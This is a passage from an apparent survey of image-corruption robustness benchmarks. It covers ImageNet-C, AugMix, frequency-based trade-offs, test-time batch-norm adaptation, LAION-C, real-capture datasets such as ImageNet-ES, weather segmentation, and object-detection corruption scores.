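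The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this disagreement counts. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for the original and the first version but only 30% for the second, with the remaining probability going to "dog" each time. The average for "cat" is 70%, and the bracket divided by three is 0.19. It would be zero if all three sets of probabilities were the same.

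Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every edit that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including noise, blur, and changes of contrast and brightness. AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%, and its mean Flip Rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4. On ImageNet-C, the gains were largest for contrast (a CE of 58 instead of 79) and motion blur (66 instead of 84), and smallest for brightness, fog and pixelation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their own baseline, which was weaker than the ResNet-50 in the original benchmark paper. Measured against that network's mCE of 76.7, the improvement is about 8 points rather than 12.

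They removed the ingredients one at a time to find out which one mattered. They tested on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes.

| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 |
| Random edits, no blending | 17.0 |
| Random edits with the penalty for disagreement | 14.7 |
| Blended edits without the penalty | 13.1 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 |

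Variety alone accounts for about ten of the nearly 16 points, and blending and the penalty account for the rest. More blending isn't always better, since adding Mixup, which blends two different photographs, raised the error to 13.3%.

### Why training with noise can hurt in fog

A method that improves robustness to one corruption can reduce robustness to another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained this with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns. Low-frequency waves represent gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves represent fine detail, such as fur or grain.

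Networks can use both the low frequencies in an image and its fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only one of these. With only low frequencies, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, yet a classifier still labelled over 30% of them correctly. With only fine detail that people can hardly see, accuracy was over 50%. An ordinary network may therefore depend on detail that a little noise or blur destroys.

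To place a corruption $c$ on this scale, they took the change it makes, $c(x)-x$, and computed how much of it is high-frequency:

$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2}$$

where $H$ removes everything except the high frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. Natural images have most of their strength in the low ones, so noise mainly drowns out detail. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

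Yin and colleagues proposed that training with noise teaches a network to ignore detail and rely on broad patterns, which helps with grain but hurts when fog alters those patterns. They tested this on several ResNet-50 networks. In one, a filter removed high frequencies from the image before it reached the first layer, and in a second, the filter removed low frequencies. Another was trained with AutoAugment, a set of image edits that a search program had selected to improve accuracy on uncorrupted images. They removed the brightness and contrast edits from this set.

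| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Trained with noise | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |

The 25-point gain on Gaussian noise was expected because the network trained on that corruption, so the losses of about 10 points in fog and 9 under low contrast are more informative. The results from the filtered networks also fit the explanation, since removing low frequencies helped in fog and hurt under noise. AutoAugment improved all five rows, which suggests that the trade-off comes from training on one narrow kind of change. Adding noise to a robot's training images to prepare it for grainy pictures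 at night could make it perform worse in fog, and a single average score might hide the loss.

The account failed one direct test. If frequency were all that mattered, training on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog should help in fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, accuracy in fog fell at every severity level, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. They suggested that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because natural images carry so much of their information there. The theory explains the side effects of noise training well but is a poor guide to what would help in fog. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to vary with the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

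### When the test resembles the training

AugMix contains no blur, yet it helps a great deal with motion blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) suggests that this is because shifting a picture sideways and blending it with the original makes it look blurred. In a small experiment, networks trained on blended geometric edits did much better on motion blur than a standard network, while those trained on blended colour edits did no better.

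They then measured resemblance for many edits. They took a trained network and used the numbers in its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, as a description of image $x$. An edit $t$ is described by the average change it causes, $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)]$. The distance between a training method and a corruption is the distance from the average corruption to the closest edit in a large random sample $A$ from that method:

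$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

They used the closest edit rather than the average one because a few training examples similar to a corruption are enough to keep the error on it low. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks on 512 combinations of nine basic edits and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, though not for brightness, the rank correlation between the error and the distance from the training edits to the corruption was above 0.6, so networks trained on closer edits tended to make fewer mistakes. This weakens the rule against training on the test corruptions, since a developer can obey it and still train on close imitations.

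To test how much of the improvement remains without that resemblance, they designed 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image. They kept the ten least like ImageNet-C and set their strength so that they were about equally hard for a standard ResNet-50. They fixed this selection method before looking at any results for the augmentation methods. The errors below are plain averages, without the AlexNet weighting.

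| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on new corruptions (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on new corruptions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

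Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of each training image, and DeepAugment distorts images by altering a neural network's internal representation of them. Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only an eighth. These figures depend on which corruptions are included. Without two of the ten new ones, a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the standard network.

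It seems unlikely that the whole pattern arises because the new corruptions are harder for any good network. Mintun and colleagues checked this with networks that don't owe their robustness mainly to augmentation. A large network pretrained on Instagram photographs had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new set, and a small vision transformer had a lower error on the new set (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%).

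*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses "specification overfitting" to mean improving a measured stand-in for a goal at the expense of the goal itself or of performance on the main task. It reviews 74 papers that measure properties other than main-task performance, and in 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve the measured results. AugMix is a milder case because it also helps with unfamiliar corruptions, though by less than its ImageNet-C score suggests.

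### Adjusting to a corruption that persists

The standard protocol treats every test image as if the network had never seen the corruption before. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues argued in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) that this underestimates robustness in many real uses. A car's camera records the same sandstorm in frame after frame, and dirt on a factory camera stays until someone wipes it off. A network could use those frames to adjust to the corruption, even without labels.

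They tested the argument with a very simple adjustment to batch normalisation. In this step, the network subtracts a mean from the signals in each internal channel and divides by a standard deviation, and it normally keeps both values from training. A corruption changes the typical signals, so the old values no longer fit and the later layers receive numbers in an unfamiliar range. Schneider and colleagues computed new values from the corrupted images:

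$$\mu_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{N+n}$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the mean and variance from training, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are those of the $n$ corrupted images, and $w$ is the weight given to the corrupted images. A larger $N$ gives more weight to the training values. With $N=16$ and eight corrupted images, $w$ is one third. The network's learned weights do not change.

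For a standard ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 76.7 to 71.4 with a single image, to 65.0 with eight and to 62.2 with the full set of images for each corruption and severity level. Networks with better training also improved, AugMix from 65.3 to 51.0 and DeepAugment with AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), a concurrent study, also found a significant improvement from updating these values.

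The result also helps explain why networks fail on corrupted images. The learned weights did not change, so the images must still have contained the useful features. Much of the damage came from signals at the wrong scale, which is easier to repair than lost information.

A control experiment supports the argument about persistence. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severity levels so that neighbouring images had different ones, the adjustment lowered the plain error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On a robot with a smeared lens, the corruption does stay the same. But the robot's successive frames show almost the same scene, whereas the images in these experiments showed many different subjects. Values computed from the robot's frames would reflect the scene as well as the smear, so the gain might be smaller. Trials of robots that adapt during a task test this more directly.

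The adjustment also did not help networks with very large training sets. A ResNeXt pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an mCE of 51.7 before the adjustment and 51.6 after, and a bigger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Vision transformers, which have become common image encoders, generally use a different kind of normalisation that stores no such values from training. The case for letting models adapt still holds, but this method suits an older kind of network.

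### LAION-C and the saturation of ImageNet-C

By 2020, a ResNeXt-101 trained on altered images had reached an mCE of 44.5 without any adjustment at test time. In 2025, DINOv3 scored 19.6, less than half of that. Given AlexNet's average error of 78.9%, this score corresponds to an error of about 15.5%, only four points above DINOv3's error on clean images. The same gap is about 37 points for ResNet-50. Researchers are still working on better training methods. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach and reports that a network's deeper layers have fewer features that stay reliable under Gaussian noise and fog.

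Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) questioned whether falling error scores still show that models can handle the unexpected. ImageNet's photographs are mostly clean, so a network trained only on them first saw ImageNet-C's corruptions in the test. Many later models trained on huge collections of web images, such as LAION-400M, where grainy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common. On this view, a good score may only reflect having seen similar corruptions in training.

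They offered three pieces of evidence. First, they searched LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions and related words and easily found similar-looking images. Second, they showed that strong models all do well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but differ widely on the new test, LAION-C. Third, they computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images as a neural network represents them. The FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

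The first piece of evidence shows that web collections contain such images. The other two are weaker, because a test can be hard for reasons other than novelty, and the FID compares whole collections without showing whether one contains a particular corruption. None of the three measures how much of a model's score comes from corrupted training images. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those images.

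Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair. They distorted 273 photographs per broad class in six artificial ways at five intensity levels, which gave 131,040 images. They tuned the levels so that the mildest was almost always easy and the strongest reduced either people or a standard vision transformer to guessing, or about 6% correct with 16 classes. They evaluated 58 vision models, and tested the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the images.

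For comparison, 19 people completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels, with the best model and the best person chosen separately for each distortion.

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
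| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts random areas sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares in a grid, in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
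| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best single model, a very large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best people, 54.1% for GPT-4o and 19.9% for a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues concluded that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. That is true of the average, but the models' large lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best model and the best person are within five points.

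People do much better in other tests. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid partly transparent geometric patterns over photographs and asked six people to choose from ten labels, with no time limit. The people were right more than 93% of the time at every pattern strength, while the best models tested were right about 87% of the time at the strongest. Time limits and the kind of pattern may both contribute to the difference between the two studies' results, so neither study settles whether people or models are more robust in general.

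The claim that ImageNet-C is saturated also needs qualifying, because the benchmark still separates some leading models. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are almost equal on clean images but about ten points apart on ImageNet-C. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66 between the two benchmarks. If there are no ties, this means the benchmarks rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

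### Does it matter if a model has seen the corruption before?

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over corruptions, and their definition doesn't require the corruptions to be new to the model. A model that recognises dogs in fog because its training images included fog is therefore robust to fog. Li and colleagues are right that a familiar corruption can't test a model's response to unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't follow that the model lacks robustness.

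A fine-tuning experiment in the LAION-C paper shows how much exposure can help. To check that the test was solvable, the researchers trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 images with LAION-C's distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 points. A developer whose delivery robot will drive through fog every winter would want that kind of gain from training on fog. A developer worried about a cracked lens or another unforeseen fault needs a test with unfamiliar distortions, such as LAION-C or the ten that Mintun and colleagues selected.

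There is also some evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation for recent scores. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often altering an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one, averaged over six groups of changes, including ImageNet-C. In a fit that included both model size and number of training images, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 12.5-point drop in this failure rate, and a tenfold increase in images with a drop of only 0.5 points. If exposure were the main cause, the amount of data would probably matter more. But the number of images is a poor guide to how many are blurred or foggy, and the larger models also tended to have more training data, so the fit can't cleanly separate the effects of size and data.

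The AugMix tests support firmer conclusions about cause, because Hendrycks and colleagues could retrain a network with one component removed and nothing else changed. But even an experiment this well controlled explains only a labelling score. At the highest level of LAION-C's sticker distortion, the patches hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models get the label right from the background that is still visible. That counts as a success in a labelling test, but a robot arm would still have to find the object and pick it up.

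## Comparisons with real photographs: do synthetic corruptions stand in for natural ones?

The fog in ImageNet-C is all computer-generated, so a classifier that handles it might still fail in real fog. In 2020 two groups of researchers tested how far scores on synthetic corruptions carry over to unaltered photographs and reached apparently opposite conclusions. Much of their disagreement came from using different kinds of "natural" photographs. Later researchers made the synthetic corruptions more realistic, or used real lamps and cameras to produce similar effects.

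### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

As with the mCE, a good result on a shifted test set may only reflect general accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a classifier exceeds the result that its clean accuracy predicts. They called this effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ predicts an ordinary classifier's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. To estimate $\beta$, they took 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet without any robustness measures, converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and fitted a straight line. The line fits almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, the new test set that Recht and colleagues built.

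For example, EfficientNet-L2 is a network trained with 300 million extra images. Its clean accuracy predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but the actual drop was 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

A training method can raise effective robustness, $\rho$, and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both the original and the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also reported relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes. For example, networks trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes the worst result among neighbouring video frames. But the attack-trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary ResNet-50.

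Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions, including 38 types of image corruption and seven natural shifts. Among classifiers with extra training data or a method meant to improve robustness, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most corruptions, but training on them gave no substantial effective robustness on the new datasets. Only larger and more varied training sets helped on several natural shifts, and they did not always help.

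The seven natural shifts were ImageNetV2; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had mislabelled; and four sets drawn from video, which may include some blur. None was a collection of foggy, noisy or blurred photographs. Taori and colleagues showed that a classifier's average score over corruptions poorly predicts how it handles new content, but they did not test whether performance on computed blur predicts performance on real blur.

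### Real blur, paintings and French shopfronts

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested classifiers on real blurry photographs. They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for the class names together with the word "blurry". They also built test sets of other natural shifts. One contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Another contains shopfronts from Google Street View, and they trained separate classifiers for it on recent North American images. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks.

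| Test images | Standard (%) | With AugMix (%) | With DeepAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C's four blurs | 65 | 54 | 55 |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Artistic renditions | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Shopfronts similar to the training images | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| Shopfronts taken with an older camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

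Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is a sound proxy for robustness to real corruptions. The model rankings support this conclusion, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 between synthetic and real blur across the ten models they tested. The size of the gains carries over much less well. AugMix and DeepAugment together cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet kept more of its gain, which was 6 points on synthetic blur and about 4 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate on real blur has a margin of roughly three points either way, so the test can't distinguish models that score within a point of each other.

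The two groups' results fit together if natural shifts are divided into degraded images and changed content. Scores on computed blur rank models well for real blur, but they are of little use for predicting performance on clear photographs that show different things, such as those from another country or a newly collected dataset. The renditions fall between these categories because they have new content but also lack the natural textures that classifiers rely on. The augmentation methods helped with them. Taori and colleagues reached a similar result, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the renditions for AugMix and DeepAugment combined. A robot that moves from one warehouse to another may meet degraded images and changed content at once, and a corruption score helps predict its performance only on the degraded images.

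### Fog that thickens with distance

ImageNet-C's blur, like its fog, ignores how far away things are. When a real camera moves sideways, nearby objects cross the image faster than distant ones and smear more. A lens also focuses at one distance and blurs what lies in front of it or behind it. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, created 20 corruptions, most of which take the scene's geometry into account. For fog they used the standard optical model:

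$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-k\,d(x)}$$

$R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $I(x)$ is the foggy image, and $A$ is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera. $t(x)$ is the fraction of an object's light that reaches the camera through the fog. It falls with the object's distance $d(x)$, and $k$ sets the density of the fog. If $k$ is 0.05 per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 78% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 8%. ImageNet-C's mildest fog reduces contrast to about 40% at every distance.

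To imitate a lens, the program divides the scene into layers by depth, blurs each layer according to its distance from the region in focus, and puts the layers back together. For motion blur, it turns the photograph into a cloud of coloured points in space, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the gaps that open up behind objects, and combines the views. ImageNet has no depth measurements, so a neural network estimates them. Kar and colleagues tested this approach on indoor scenes with known depth. A model's errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with the true depth.

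For corruptions that also exist in ImageNet-C, the 3D benchmark matches ImageNet-C's average damage at each severity level, using a standard measure of similarity to the clean image. Classifiers follow broadly the same trends on both benchmarks, but some differences between training methods are smaller on the 3D one. ANT has a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, while the two do about equally well on the 3D benchmark. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helps much more on ImageNet-C.

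Kar and colleagues also trained a network to estimate which way each surface in a scene faces. Training on ImageNet-C's corruptions cut its error on those same corruptions by 10%, but on the depth-based ones by only 3%. Adding the depth-based corruptions to the training raised these reductions to 17% and 12%. On images refocused with Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, training on ImageNet-C's corruptions alone cut the error by 17%, and training on both kinds cut it by 37%.

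The After Effects images were also the main check on realism. The network's errors on 200 of them had a correlation of 0.80 with its errors under the 3D focus corruptions, and a clearly weaker correlation with its errors under ImageNet-C's defocus blur. The physics of the 3D corruptions is better, but because the check compares one rendering with another, it doesn't establish that scores on them predict performance on real out-of-focus photographs better than scores on ImageNet-C's blur do.

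The computed versions leave out more than distance. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out that similar-looking blurs have different causes. Defocus depends on aperture and focus, motion blur on movement during the exposure, and some smoothing comes from the camera's image processing. They argue that an object detector that withstands computed Gaussian blur may therefore fail under motion blur. This is plausible, but their benchmark also consists of computed degradations, so its results can't confirm the argument.

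### The same picture under different camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room with two ceiling lamps. They photographed each one with the lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and many combinations of light sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images, each with a clean original. The table gives accuracy on the test half.

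| Model | Original photographs (%) | Automatic exposure (%) | Average of manual settings (%) | Best manual setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The camera settings mattered as much as the choice of model. EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. The figures for the best setting are somewhat optimistic because Baek and colleagues picked that setting by its accuracy on the test images.

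They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the originals from the other half of the dataset. Adding AugMix, DeepAugment and some simpler edits raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 49.6% to 49.1%. When real captures replaced half the training images instead, accuracy rose to 55.8% on ImageNet-ES but only to 51.8% on ImageNet-C. With both, the network reached 57.9% on ImageNet-C and 53.7% on ImageNet-ES.

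In the table, however, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix beats the plain one by 11 points on the manual settings and by 21 with automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues list a larger training set for that network, so augmentation may not account for the whole gain. The fine-tuning experiment used only 1,000 original photographs, which may be too few for these methods to work as intended. The results show that a gain on ImageNet-C need not appear under real changes of light and exposure, but not that augmentation is generally useless there.

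A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting affects it less than a solid object. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 captures of pictures that do not emit light, under six lighting conditions. They also used a program that takes several shots at different camera settings and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. This improved accuracy by up to 47.58%, with a capture time as short as 0.16 seconds. A robot could also take a better picture, but a fixed set of corrupted files can't measure that benefit.

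Because both datasets start from known pictures, researchers can test whether computed corruptions predict which images a classifier will mislabel when a real camera photographs them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 44 classifiers in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They applied nine types of corruption to 1,000 pictures at severity levels 2 and 4, then averaged the probability each classifier gave to the correct label across the corrupted versions of each picture. Among the pictures a classifier labelled correctly when clean, they treated those with the lowest averages as the riskiest.

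The 20% of pictures ranked riskiest using the computed corruptions contained 67% of the classifiers' failures on mild recaptures from a screen and 45% on mild recaptures of printed pictures. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the failures, so the computed corruptions are informative. But ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean picture alone captured 58% and 36%, so most of the predictive power was available without any corruption. The corruptions added about nine percentage points in each case.

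### Real weather and the missing clean copy

Weather is harder to stage than lighting. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used ACDC, an existing collection of street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. They tested about two dozen models for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel as road, car, person and so on. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. They compared the models' scores on ACDC with their scores on Cityscapes images that the researchers had corrupted at severity level 3.

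| Computed corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that computed corruptions are a reliable proxy for natural ones on average, but not for every condition. Computed snow was the best match even though it looks quite different from real snow, so a corruption's realism isn't a good guide to whether it predicts performance. The weak result for night is not surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter. The individual figures are also imprecise because so few models were tested. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.65.

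The average of 0.759 also has the problem that effective robustness was designed to solve. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated plain scores, so a generally better model would tend to score higher on both computed corruptions and weather, even if robustness to one had nothing to do with robustness to the other. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, show how strong this common factor can be. From clean ImageNet photographs alone, they computed how much a classifier's outputs vary within a class compared with between classes. Across 27 classifiers, this number had a rank correlation of 0.984 with accuracy on ObjectNet and at least 0.905 with performance on ImageNet-C. High correlations between plain scores are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show that a corruption test adds anything to a clean one.

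Found photographs of bad conditions also lack a clean copy of the same scene at the same moment. A ResNet-50 mislabels 58.7% of the real blurry photographs, but some may show small or unusual objects that would be hard to recognise even if sharp, so the loss due to blur, which ImageNet-C measures directly, is unknown. Selection is also a problem, because people rarely upload photographs that are too blurred to make out, whereas a robot's camera records every frame.

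Some researchers try to narrow the gap by fitting synthetic weather to real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, limits the strength of its synthetic rain and snow so that certain image statistics stay within the range measured in real bad weather. According to its documentation, this does not check whether models would rank the same way in real weather. Dirt on lenses is often synthetic too, unlike the real oil in the doll trials. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a driving dataset, divides each image into a ten-by-ten grid and adds random patches of dirt, which are more prominent where the scene is bright.

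*WeatherBench* (2025) shows that paired photographs can be staged outdoors. It contains aligned pairs with and without real rain, snow or haze, collected to train programs that remove weather from images. Programs trained on these pairs generally did better on three other sets of real photographs than programs trained on a mixture of established datasets. This suggests that the established datasets don't fully capture real weather, although differences in the scenes could also contribute. Running classifiers on both photographs in each pair would measure how much accuracy they lose because of real rain, which a comparison between different streets can't do.

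## The same design in other tasks: detection, driving perception, speech and vision-language models

Besides classifying objects, a robot has to locate them, judge how far away they are and sometimes follow spoken instructions. Since 2019 researchers have built corruption benchmarks for these tasks too. Most follow ImageNet-C in using a fixed list of corruptions, graded severity levels and an averaged score, and some also keep the rule against training on the test corruptions. Other parts of the design had to change, because JPEG compression doesn't apply to laser scans, and detection scores have to account for misplaced boxes as well as wrong labels. Almost all of these tests are still open-loop.

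### Object detection: mPC and the imagecorruptions library

An object detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at five severity levels to three standard datasets. Pascal VOC and COCO show everyday scenes, and Cityscapes shows streets. They reserved ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions for development and told researchers not to train on any of the corruptions.

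Researchers score object detectors by average precision (AP) rather than an error rate, because a detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there or put the box in the wrong place. They divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area the two cover, and count the detection as correct if the result exceeds a threshold. A box of the right size that sits a quarter of its width too far to the left gets 0.75/1.25, or 0.6, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 and fails one of 0.75. AP combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of objects that the detector finds. For Pascal VOC the threshold is 0.5, while for COCO and Cityscapes the score is an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

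The benchmark's main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), where $P_{c,s}$ is the AP under corruption $c$ at severity level $s$:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Higher is better. The relative score, rPC, is the share of clean performance that the detector keeps under corruption. Neither score uses a baseline such as AlexNet, so a point of AP counts the same under every corruption.

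Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from an AP of 80.5 to an mPC of 48.6 on Pascal VOC, from 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes, keeping 60%, 50% and 33% of its clean score. The corruptions were the same on all three datasets. The loss may have been largest on Cityscapes because it contains many small objects. If so, a robot looking for screws on a workbench could lose more accuracy than one looking for chairs.

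Like ImageNet-C's relative mCE, rPC can make a weak model look robust. Michaelis and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on COCO images repainted in the styles of various artworks. This raised rPC from 50% to 66%, but lowered AP on clean images from 36.3 to 21.5 and mPC from 18.2 to 14.1. Training on the original and repainted images together worked better, with an mPC of 20.4 and a clean AP of 34.6. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC, which avoids this problem.

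They also compared improving the detector's backbone, which turns the image into features, with improving its head, which uses those features to place and label boxes. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with a large ResNeXt raised the clean AP by 5.0 points and the mPC by 5.2, so corruption didn't reduce the gain. Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate head, gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. A better head can't recover information that the backbone has lost. If the same holds for robots, the choice of image encoder matters more than the part of the policy that chooses actions, though these tests can't establish that.

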